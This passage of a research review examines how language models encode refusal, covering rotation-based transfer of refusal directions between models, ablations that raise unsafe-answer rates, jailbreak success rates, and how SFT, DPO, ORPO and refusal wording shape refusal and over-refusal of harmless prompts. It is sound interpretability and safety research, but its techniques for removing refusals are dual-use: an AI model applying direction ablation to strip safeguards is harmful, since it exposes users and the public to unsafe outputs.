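The rotated direction met the criterion in 11 of the 12 models. The twelfth had a relative effect of 0.43, which seems to be due to a problem with the fit rather than a different mechanism. When the researchers refitted the rotations after putting every dimension on the same scale, that model's relative effect rose to 1.05 and a different model narrowly missed the criterion.

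### Whether the rotated direction is the target's own

Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can map the refusal direction from one model to another. They do not conclude that the rotated direction is the target model's own refusal direction, or that the two pretraining runs learned the same refusal mechanism in different coordinates.

One reason is that the fit relied on the chat template, the fixed tokens that surround every request. About half of the activation pairs came from these tokens. The rotated donor directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with those in the models built on base model 1, but only 0.12 to 0.30 when the fit excluded the template tokens.

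Including the template in the fit is defensible because all the refusal directions in this study come from template tokens. Activations on the instruction text may vary little along the directions that matter at those tokens, so a rotation fitted only to that text could map these directions almost anywhere. But the rotation that best aligns the two models on instructions does not map one model's refusal direction onto the other's, as it would if a single, well-determined rotation related the models.

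The size of the effect also did not track how closely the directions matched. For three models built on base model 2, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to any of the target's candidate directions had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. For three built on base model 1, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. The first result could be a ceiling effect, because a partly aligned direction may be enough to remove almost all refusals. The researchers could not explain the second result this way.

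A possible explanation is that the rotated directions closely matched candidates that were themselves weak. In the models built on base model 1, even their own directions at layer 11 and the sixth token had only 26% to 36% of the effect of the directions chosen by the search. The two donor directions from this location also had the lowest relative effects in these models, 0.59 and 0.68. The researchers did not test this explanation.

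Directions also transferred less exactly between pretraining runs than between post-training seeds. When two models shared a base model, each direction produced nearly the same non-refusal rate in both. After rotation into a model with a different base, a direction produced a rate that differed by as much as 30 percentage points from its rate in the model it came from.

The fitting data creates another difficulty. Half the instructions were harmful and half were harmless, so the contrast between them was one of the differences that the rotation had to match. Such a rotation might well map one model's average difference between harmful and harmless prompts onto the other's, even if the two models used that difference in different ways. If the mismatched map paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it is a weaker control than it looks, because this would destroy the contrast as well as the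 pairing of individual prompts. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt. Fitting the rotation to ordinary text that includes the chat template but no harmful requests would be better still.

Bosco and Srinivasan partly addressed this by training a classifier to detect harmful prompts from one model's activations, then using a rotation to apply it to another model. When they left the hardest category of prompts out of the fit, the transferred classifier scored 0.75 and the target model's own classifier 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rotation therefore captured more than the kinds of harm used to fit it, though the fitting data still contained other harmful prompts.

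Their main experiment shows that a successful rotation implies little about the rest of the mechanism. They carried a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, into Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information through the text in an internal state that it updates at every token. Ablating the rotated direction raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe answers from 10.5% to 44.0%. Ablating its own refusal direction raised the rate to 41.5%, while ablating a random direction put through the same rotation gave a rate of 9.0%.

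Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is a single representation shared across architectures. The direction may be shared, but the two models can't be using the same components, because one has no attention heads. Two pretraining runs of a transformer could likewise share a refusal direction, after rotation, and still compute it differently.

The result was less clear in RWKV-6, a recurrent model. The rotated refusal direction raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but a random direction raised it to 32.3%. More than half of the increase could therefore have come from disturbing the model in ways unrelated to refusal.

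Good fits are also common between models that are not closely related. One model's activations can be rotated exactly onto another's whenever their pairwise inner products match, which only requires each prompt to be as similar to every other prompt in one model as it is in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a partial match of this kind across models. Before any fitting, the cosine similarities among words in one model correlated with those in another at between 0.24 and 0.77, and a rotation then fitted well. Much of a good fit may therefore reflect the structure of language rather than a shared way of refusing.

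McCann found direct evidence that components can differ even where activations align. In small transformers trained to track nested brackets, the runs shared the same frozen input and output weights and gave nearly identical outputs. McCann aligned the other weights as closely as possible, then measured how much ablating each of ten components changed the output. These effects correlated between runs at 0.52 to 0.69, below the 0.99 McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match.

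These correlations may be too low, because the alignment search may have paired the wrong attention heads. But correlations were also low between the Pythia models. After rotation, the activity of individual autoencoder features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well overall. Neither experiment involved refusal.

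The ablation test is also too coarse to detect a known difference. Models fine-tuned on the same data refuse noticeably different jailbreaks, yet the rotated directions passed the test in nearly every case. Ablation doesn't show which prompts activate a direction, and two models could share the last step of refusal even if different prompts trigger it.

### How the direction relates to differences in refusal

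Chang and colleagues examined this by comparing projections. A prompt's projection is the component of its activation along the model's own refusal direction. Each projection is a single number, so they could compare two models' projections without rotating one model's activations to align with the other's.

At layer 11 and the sixth token, the projections of same-base models had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 after correction for noise, depending on the base model. For same-data models, the averages were 0.42 to 0.67. Rotation alone can't explain this gap, because it doesn't change any of the projections.

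The researchers then tested whether these differences matched differences in behaviour. For every prompt, they subtracted one model's projection from the other's and did the same with the two non-refusal rates. They call the correlation between these two sets of differences, corrected for noise and with its sign reversed, the within-pair link. It is positive if the model with the larger projection on a prompt tends to refuse that prompt more often.

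Suppose that on four prompts, model A's projections minus model B's are 2, 1, 0 and −1 units, and A's non-refusal rates minus B's are −30, −10, −5 and +15 percentage points. The correlation is −0.98, so the link is 0.98, and differences in projection account for nearly all the differences in refusal.

The correlation between projections and behaviour was much weaker in real models. Across 72 pairs of models trained on the same data, from 24 pretraining datasets, it was 0.306 at layer 11 and the sixth token, and 0.575 at layer 13 and the last token. Squaring these correlations shows that the projections account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour at the first location and 33% at the second.

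The researchers found the better location by exploring the original twelve models, then registered it before analysing models from the other 24 datasets. It gave the higher link in all 24, so its advantage in the original models was not just luck. The search for a refusal direction could not have selected this location, because that search considers only layers 0 to 11. A direction that works well for ablation may therefore not be the best one for explaining why two models behave differently.

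A measurement this late in the network might only reflect a decision the model has already made. To check this, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at layer 13 and calculated how strongly it already favoured a refusal. This score had a correlation of only 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the projections' correlation slightly, from 0.575 to 0.528.

A comparison with a "harm" direction was less successful. The researchers calculated this direction from the same instructions but read it at the instruction's last token. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the projections along it depended almost entirely on which token that was, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, and the researchers don't know what the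 direction represented. The same procedure measured different things in models pretrained on the same data, which a study of one run per dataset could not have shown.

A correlation doesn't establish that differences in projection cause differences in refusal, so Chang and colleagues also changed the projections. They took a model $M$ and a model $O$ from another pretraining run on the same data. While $M$ was processing each prompt and writing its response, they shifted its activations at layer 13 along its own refusal direction. The size of the shift gave the prompt the same standardized projection in $M$ as it had in $O$. They then measured how far $M$'s refusal profile had moved towards $O$'s:

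$$\text{closure}=\frac{r(M',O)-r(M,O)}{r(M,M_{\text{twin}})-r(M,O)}$$

Here $M'$ is the edited model, $M_{\text{twin}}$ is a model with the same base as $M$ but a different post-training seed, and each $r$ is a corrected profile correlation. A closure of 0 means that the edit did not change the similarity between the two profiles, and a closure of 1 means that the edited model resembled $O$ as closely as $M$ resembled its twin.

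The average closure over 12 tests was 0.492 (95% interval 0.469 to 0.515). In the first three tests, the correlation with $O$ rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90, compared with 0.98 for a twin. Giving the projections to the wrong prompts made the profiles much less similar, with a closure of −1.23. Repeating the edit at layer 11 and the sixth token gave a closure of only 0.03.

One number per prompt is therefore enough to close about half of the gap between two pretraining runs. This doesn't require the two models to share a mechanism. If $O$'s projections predict which prompts it refuses, and $M$'s refusals respond to shifts along its own direction, the edit should make $M$ behave more like $O$ however each model arrives at its projections. The other half of the gap could come from other directions, or from how later layers turn the projection into a response. The experiment also doesn't explain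 why the two models give the same prompt different projections, which depends on everything they compute before layer 13.

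## Comparing supervised fine-tuning with preference and reasoning-based training

Runs trained with different methods minimize different losses, so they could more easily learn different mechanisms than runs that share a loss and differ only in their seed. They are also harder to compare fairly, because the methods need different kinds of data and rarely produce models that refuse alike.

### What each loss changes

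The first token of a reply often determines whether the model goes on to refuse. To choose it, the model gives every possible token $k$ a score $o_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the example answer opens with token $r$, SFT pushes the scores by

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial o_k}=\mathbf{1}[k=r]-p_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=r]$ is 1 for token $r$ and 0 for every other token. In a DPO pair, let the preferred answer open with $w$ and the rejected answer with $l$. The push from the first token is then

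$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial o_k}=\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=w]-\mathbf{1}[k=l]\big)$$

where $z$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is 0 at the first step.

Suppose the model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.90, "Sure" 0.06 and "The" 0.04. SFT on a refusal pushes the score of "I" up by 0.10, "Sure" down by 0.06 and "The" down by 0.04. If the preferred answer opens with "I" and the rejected one with "Sure", the first DPO step with $\beta=0.1$ pushes "I" up by 0.05 and "Sure" down by 0.05, and leaves "The" alone. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99, the SFT push on it shrinks to 0.01, but the first push of a DPO run started from this model is still 0.05. If both answers open with "I", their effects on the first token cancel and DPO can learn only from later tokens.

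SFT lowers the probability of a compliant answer only as a side effect of raising the probability of a refusal, whereas DPO acts on the gap between the two probabilities. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) illustrates how much this difference can matter. Before training, Ministral-8B gave the better of two legal answers the higher probability in 56.8% of test pairs. SFT raised this to 60.3%, and DPO on the same data with the same training budget raised it to 72.7%.

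Both losses act on every layer at once, so these formulas don't predict which attention heads or MLP blocks will change. They do suggest that the mechanisms could differ, because SFT from a base model has to make refusal likely where it was unlikely before, while DPO can succeed just by widening an existing gap in likelihood between refusing and complying.

Reasoning-based SFT uses the ordinary SFT loss, but each example answer contains a chain of reasoning before the refusal or helpful reply. The first token may start this chain for both harmful and harmless requests, so the model doesn't need to have decided between refusing and helping by the end of the prompt. It can decide while writing the chain, and attention heads can carry that decision forward to the answer.

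Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty to the SFT loss. The penalty compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, where the odds are an answer's probability divided by the probability of not giving it. ORPO needs no reference model, so researchers can apply it directly to a base model. ORPO and SFT share part of their loss, so some resemblance between them is likely.

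### What DPO inherits from SFT

Because DPO normally starts from an SFT model that already refuses, it is not an independent route to refusal.

Chang and colleagues tested how much a DPO model's refusals depend on the SFT model it starts from. When they applied their DPO stage to the Allen Institute's SFT model, the result refused within 1.0 percentage points of the institute's DPO model on all seven sources of prompts, and the two refusal profiles had a corrected correlation of 0.996. When they started from their own SFT model, the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks differed from the institute's by 5.2 points. Changing only the SFT model, with the DPO seed fixed, accounted for 4.2 of those points. However, the gap is within the spread between their own DPO seeds, so seed variation could also have produced it.

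DPO can also enlarge differences that were hard to see beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the F statistic for differences in refusal among the six branches rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after they were all trained with the same DPO recipe.

If an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it have the same refusal direction, DPO may have left the direction unchanged. Testing whether DPO would produce that direction by itself requires starting from a model that does not yet refuse.

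### Three methods on three models

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) was an early comparison of SFT, DPO and unlearning (training a model to lose a capability). According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, all three methods made only minimal changes to MLP weights, which explained why their safeguards failed.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for differences instead. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with SFT, reasoning-based SFT and ORPO, which gave nine models. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning chains.

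ORPO was trained on different data from the other methods, although the paper describes the data as fixed. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 safety prompts. This was nearly three times as many safety prompts as the other methods used, and the set apparently contained none of their 16,000 harmless prompts. In the Llama and Gemma runs, which all used three passes over the data and batches of 128, ORPO also made only about 260 weight updates, compared with about 470 for the other methods. Any difference between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data as easily as from the loss.

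The Qwen runs may have started from a different kind of model than the others. The paper calls all three starting models base models, but it also describes Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode that can be switched on and off, which suggests it had already been through post-training. Before the new training, it refused 17.2% of harmless prompts in the researchers' test, compared with 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma.

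### Whether the models behaved alike

Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 WildJailbreak jailbreaks and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which covered direct requests and six types of attack. Attack success is the percentage of responses that a judge model rated as harmful. They also counted how many of 250 harmless XSTest prompts each model refused, using a list of typical refusal phrases to identify refusals.

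| Starting model | Method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Reasoning-based SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning-based SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
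| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | Reasoning-based SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

No two methods produced matching behaviour from the same starting model. Any two differ by more than 17 percentage points on at least one of the three tests. The Llama models trained with SFT and ORPO differ by 33 points on StrongREJECT, so we should expect some internal difference between them.

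The Qwen models trained with the two kinds of SFT have the closest attack success rates, differing by 1.3 points on WildJailbreak and 3.1 on StrongREJECT. Even these models don't meet the standard proposed earlier, which requires the whole 95% interval for a difference to lie within 3 points. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent, the interval on WildJailbreak runs from about −1.7 to 4.3 points.

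The models' refusal rates do not match on harmless prompts, where the SFT model refused 156 of the 250 and the reasoning model refused 60. They therefore treated at least 96 prompts differently, which alone could account for an internal difference. The researchers also ran the reasoning model with its thinking mode on and the SFT model with it off.

Attack success is also an imperfect measure of refusal. A model that misunderstands a jailbreak and writes something harmless gets the same score as one that refuses. This matters most for ORPO, which may have damaged Llama's general ability. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after reasoning-based SFT and 28.5% after ORPO.

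ORPO has damaged a Llama model in another study. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On a test of conversation and reasoning, the model's average score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10 after ORPO but stayed above 6.2 after every other method.

### How the refusal directions compare

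Nguyen and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at every layer of each model from the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For all three starting models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning-based SFT direction. All three training methods also moved the refusal direction away from that of the starting model.

The pattern across layers depended on the model. The paper plots most of the cosines without giving their values.

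- **Gemma:** The directions from all three methods became more similar in layers 13 to 21. The cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers.
- **Qwen:** Only the SFT and ORPO directions became more similar in the middle layers. The direction from reasoning-based SFT stayed apart throughout.
- **Llama:** The directions became more similar in the middle layers too, but less than in the other two models.

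Noise in the choice of prompts can't easily explain cosines of 0.72 to 0.8. When the researchers resampled the prompts within a Gemma model, the resulting directions had cosines above 0.9 with one another. In the trained Qwen models, resampling gave cosines of only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers, so small differences between methods are weaker evidence in those layers.

SFT and ORPO produced similar directions even though these two methods had the least data in common. The two kinds of SFT used the same prompts, but their directions were further apart than those of SFT and ORPO. The content of the answers, including whether they had a reasoning chain, seems to have mattered more than the choice of prompts.

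The reasoning models may still refuse by the same mechanism as the other models. The Gemma and Qwen reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before every answer, so their decision to refuse may come after the end of the prompt. The paper does not specify the token position for its directions. If that position was the end of the prompt, a model that makes the same decision later would appear to have a different direction.

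A delayed decision seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though Llama offers only partial evidence for this. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, Llama's reasoning model often refuses direct harmful requests without first writing a reasoning chain. The direct requests in the measurement set were of this kind, and Llama's reasoning direction still differed from the other two.

### Replacing activations layer by layer

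To find the components that affect refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and on its harmless partner, and record the activations. For each run, calculate $L$, the score of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token.
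2. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace the residual stream at one layer with its value from the harmless prompt. Repeat this for every layer and keep the five layers with the largest effects.
3. Estimate the effect of each attention head and MLP block in those five layers from gradients, which is much faster than patching each one.
4. Patch the MLP blocks and the five highest-ranked heads individually to measure their effects directly.

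The effect of a patch is

$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers $L$ to 3, the effect is $(3-6)/(-4-6)=0.3$, so the component normally promotes refusal. If patching raises $L$ to 9, the effect is −0.3, so the component normally suppresses refusal.

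In Llama, attention head 25 in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT, at −0.33. It also suppressed refusal after the other two methods, but less strongly (−0.20 after reasoning-based SFT and −0.15 after ORPO). The model trained with reasoning-based SFT depended mainly on the MLP block in layer 31, which had an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks.

In Gemma's SFT and ORPO models, every component tested promoted refusal, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47. In the reasoning model, the layer 37 MLP promoted refusal (0.25), but the layer 39 MLP suppressed it (−0.44), and the attention heads had effects of at most 0.09 in either direction.

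In Qwen, MLP blocks mattered most after all three methods. Late MLP blocks promoted refusal after SFT and ORPO; the layer 32 block had an effect of 0.48 after ORPO. After reasoning-based SFT, the layer 31 block had the largest effect and suppressed refusal (−0.36).

The patching results therefore agree with the direction results in Gemma and Qwen, where reasoning-based SFT again differs from the other two methods. The Llama results are less clear, because its SFT model relied more on an attention head while the other two models relied more on MLP blocks.

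This search chose the five layers with the largest effects, which favours late layers, where the model prepares its output, over earlier layers that may detect harm. By the end of the last layer, the residual stream at the final token determines the probabilities of the next token, so replacing it there must give an effect close to 1, whatever the mechanism. Two models could detect harm in the same way and still differ in these results.

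The search also covered different layers in different models. In Gemma, it covered layers 37 to 41 after SFT, but layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40 after reasoning-based SFT. The top component after ORPO was the MLP block in layer 38, which the search did not cover in the reasoning model.

Llama's SFT model gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play attacks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it was vulnerable because its refusals relied on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording, but they didn't test this by changing the heads and measuring attack success again. Gemma's SFT model was also vulnerable to role-play attacks, although its effects were spread evenly over heads and MLP blocks.

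### How stable the results were

To test the component rankings, the researchers resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times and correlated each new ranking with the original. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed.

| Starting model | Method | Top component | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | Layer 30, head 25 | 0.75 |
| Llama | Reasoning-based SFT | Layer 31 MLP | 0.81 |
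| Llama | ORPO | Layer 29 MLP | 0.63 |
| Gemma | SFT | Layer 40 MLP | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Reasoning-based SFT | Layer 39 MLP | 0.93 |
| Gemma | ORPO | Layer 38 MLP | 0.39 |
| Qwen | SFT | Layer 32 MLP | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Reasoning-based SFT | Layer 31 MLP | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | Layer 32 MLP | 0.87 |

Gemma's low correlations after SFT and ORPO make sense, because components with nearly equal effects can easily swap ranks. The top component in each of these models dropped out of the top five in about a fifth of the resamples, so the rankings are too unstable to conclude that SFT uses layer 40 and ORPO layer 38. Qwen's rankings are much more reliable, and its SFT and ORPO models share a top component.

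Repeated measurements of a single checkpoint also varied. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Gemma's ORPO model twice with the same hardware, software and numerical precision, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) in the first run and answered them in the second.

The steering results varied too. The researchers added each model's refusal direction at one of two sets of layers, with strengths starting at zero, which should change nothing. But at zero strength, Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% on the multiple-choice questions with one set of layers and 57.0% with the other. They say the code that intervenes on the activations can itself alter the results.

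The SFT and reasoning models, which match most closely in behaviour, responded differently when steered with their own directions. On Qwen, adding the SFT model's direction in its late layers at the highest strength lowered attack success from 31.2% to 20.4%. The same test on the reasoning model lowered it only from 32.4% to 30.8%. But each figure comes from a single evaluation of 250 prompts, and the reasoning model also wrote a reasoning chain that could have counteracted the steering.

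A more basic problem is that the researchers trained each method only once per starting model, always with the same seed, so a second training run might give a different ranking. The random-seed experiments described above suggest that the refusal direction would change only slightly, but nobody has checked this for these nine models.

The same result appeared in all three starting models, which partly makes up for this. If the method whose direction differed most were random, it would be the same for all three models about one time in nine. So there is some support for the finding that reasoning-based SFT differs from the other methods, but the detailed claims about individual heads and layers rest on single runs.

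### Released checkpoints from Llama and OLMo

Developers often publish checkpoints from several stages of post-training, so researchers can compare them without training anything. But a later stage usually uses new data as well as a new method. Two checkpoints may also come from separate projects, so that neither was trained from the other, like the Tülu SFT model and Meta's Instruct model in the study by Du and colleagues.

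The low similarity between the base model's refusal direction and the later ones may be partly due to where Du and colleagues measured them. Their search selected layer 11 in all three models, but it selected the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. The base model also used a simpler chat template, so these positions held different text.

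The intervention results, which don't depend on comparing angles, show partial transfer between the two post-trained models. Adding the SFT model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for its own direction. However, ablating the SFT direction left about a third of the Instruct model's refusals in place. The SFT direction can therefore trigger refusal in the Instruct model, but that model's refusals don't depend on it alone.

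Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but the Instruct model only 8%. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse in general, and that DPO reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. They didn't test this explanation, and the two models differ in much more than DPO.

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly, but their results for a small Qwen model fit this less well. Ablating the base model's direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat from 85% to 13%, while ablating the chat model's own direction lowered them to 4%. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the base model's direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%. How much of the mechanism exists before post-training may therefore vary between models.

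Labunets studied successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, an intermediate reinforcement-learning checkpoint and the final Instruct model. The refusal directions in the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints were closely aligned with the final model's direction across layers. The lengths of the directions and the stable rank of the activations, a measure of how many directions they effectively occupy, were also largely the same in these checkpoints. The base model had no direction whose ablation noticeably changed its few refusals.

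We would expect the SFT and DPO directions to align closely if DPO kept the direction it inherited, so their alignment is little evidence that the two methods would find the same direction separately. The weaker effect of ablation in the SFT checkpoint is more surprising, and suggests that refusal came to depend more on the same direction during later training. Labunets calls the comparison descriptive, since more than the training method changed between stages. The experiment also estimated and ablated each direction on the same 60 harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how well the directions work on new prompts.

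In both Llama and OLMo, the model trained only with SFT kept more of its refusals after its own refusal direction was ablated. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar pattern in their Llama models: ablation removed far fewer refusals after training to imitate safe answers than after training to match the original model's output scores. Imitation may therefore tend to spread refusal beyond a single direction.

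That would be a real effect of the training method, but there are other explanations. The Allen Institute produced both the Tülu and the OLMo SFT models, so the cause could be something in its data, such as the wording of the refusals. The result from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could also depend on where they measured the direction. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ablate directions in the models they trained, so we can't use those models to choose between these explanations.

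### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained one base model to refuse harmful requests with SFT and, separately, with DPO, matched the two resulting models' behaviour, and repeated the runs over several seeds. Existing studies cover only parts of this design.

The closest study is on mathematics. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT and with DPO, starting from the same weights and drawing on the same set of sampled solutions. The weight changes from the two methods had a cosine similarity of only about 0.06. The weight changes from two variants of SFT, one that drops wrong solutions and one that gives them less weight, had cosine similarities of about 0.97 with those from ordinary SFT.

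Changing the seed can also produce a low cosine between weight changes, so the low cosine between SFT and DPO isn't enough to conclude that the two models work differently. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a second seed, the two weight changes had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Averaging them left the loss almost unchanged, so the runs had found equivalent solutions with very different weights. The SFT and DPO runs shared a seed, which makes their low cosine harder to dismiss.

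Another of their measurements more clearly separates the effect of the training method from that of the random seed. For each weight matrix, they found the output direction that training had changed most. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between SFT runs with different seeds, but only 0.11 between SFT and DPO runs.

Even this difference may not come from the loss. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs of solutions, compared with about 75,000 solutions for SFT. SFT also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 94.0% to 87.6%, while DPO barely changed it, at 94.2%.

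Preference methods also differ from one another, so results for ORPO may not hold for DPO. Sinha and colleagues found that both methods made preferred and rejected answers harder to distinguish using the internal activations of Llama and Qwen. DPO mainly rotated features that the original model already had, whereas ORPO weakened them. The study used general preference data, started from models that were already post-trained, and did not include SFT.

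*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that safety training with SFT disrupts features mostly in earlier layers, unlike SFT on other tasks. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traces the effects of preference training in Llama-3.2-1B mainly to the middle layers. The two studies used different measurements and training tasks, so this difference in layers can't be attributed to the training method.

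*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and ORPO with an unmodified model on refusing questions that an image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. But a model could decline such questions without detecting any harm.

A direct test could start with a model that follows instructions but whose post-training included no refusals. The experimenter would train copies on the same harmful prompts and refusals, some with SFT and others with DPO, using at least three seeds per method. DPO would also need a compliant answer to every prompt. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let the experimenter choose SFT and DPO models with matching refusal profiles, even if refusal developed faster with one method. The experimenter could then ablate each model's refusal direction in all the others. If directions transferred well between seeds of one method but poorly between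 methods, the loss would be the most likely cause, though the compliant answers used only in DPO could also contribute. Training a third group with ORPO on the same pairs as DPO would help separate these two explanations.

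## Comparing runs trained on differently worded refusals

Two developers could use the same method to train models to refuse the same requests, but write different example refusals. One might open every refusal with "I'm sorry", while the other varies the opening. Both models could have the same refusal rate, because a judge counts both "I'm sorry, but I can't help" and "Unfortunately, that would be illegal" as refusals. But the training loss depends on the exact tokens, so wording can affect the mechanism without affecting the rate.

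Released models often begin their refusals in only a few ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" begins the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals to answer questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and almost none of its other answers.

### How wording changes what triggers a refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the wording of refusals while keeping the prompts fixed. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answer to each harmful request explained why it was a problem, and they varied the text before that explanation. The table shows how often the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models answered harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

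| Opening of the training refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (explanation only) | 2% | 71% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements | 2% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 2% | 44% |
| A standard refusal statement | 2% | 39% |

"Thank you for asking!" doesn't express a refusal, but training on answers that opened with it made the model refuse harmless requests almost as often as training with a standard refusal statement did. Using the same opening consistently therefore seems to matter, as well as what the opening means. Only the answers to harmful requests had this opening, so the model could learn to associate it with any prompt that looked dangerous.

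To find which words influenced each model, Kim and Kim removed one word at a time from each prompt and measured the effect on the model's uncertainty about its first token. They classified the influential words by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. The model trained on explanations alone relied on words that carried the prompt's meaning in 78 cases. The model trained with standard refusal statements did so in 7, and relied on risky-sounding words such as "kill" in 48.

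The two models seem to detect harm differently, although they answer equally few AdvBench requests. But they also treat harmless requests very differently, so they would fail the test for matched behaviour proposed earlier.

### The gradient from the first token of a refusal

The loss on a refusal's first token shows how a repeated opening could affect the refusal direction. Let $h$ be the vector that the model's last matrix reads just before the reply begins. This matrix holds a vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ and gives the token a score of $o_k=w_k^{\top}h+b_k$, where $b_k$ is a constant. If the example refusal opens with token $r$, the SFT loss on that token is $\ell=-\log p_r$. Its derivative with respect to $o_k$ is $p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=r]$, the reverse of the push on the scores described earlier, and the derivative of $o_k$ with respect to $h$ is $w_k$. The chain rule then gives

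$$\nabla_h\ell=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=r]\big)w_k=\sum_k p_kw_k-w_r$$

Training lowers the loss, so it pushes $h$ the opposite way, along $w_r-\sum_k p_kw_k$. This moves $h$ towards the opening token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with the vectors (3, 0) for "I", (0, 2) for "Sure" and (0, −2) for "The". On one prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the weighted average of the vectors is (0.6, 0.4). On another, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the average is (0.3, −0.2). Each push is the vector of the refusal's first token minus the average for that prompt. If both example refusals open with "I", the pushes are (2.4, −0.4) and (2.7, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.97. If the second refusal opens with "The" instead, its push is (−0.3,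 −1.8), which is perpendicular to the first.

Training on a thousand refusals that all open with "I" would push each one's activation towards the same vector, whatever the requests were about. This shared push would be hidden only if the model's predictions differed a great deal between prompts.

Labunets tested whether such pushes resemble the refusal direction in the finished OLMo 2 1B Instruct model. For each prompt, Labunets took one very small training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the original weights. Steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way. The match was only partial, since the main axis of the changes at layer 7 had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. The steps also started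 from a model that had already learned to refuse, so they don't show what happened when it first learned.

### The stable rank of the example answers

Labunets uses stable rank to measure how concentrated the example answers and the activation changes are. For a matrix $M$ with largest singular value $\sigma_1$, it is

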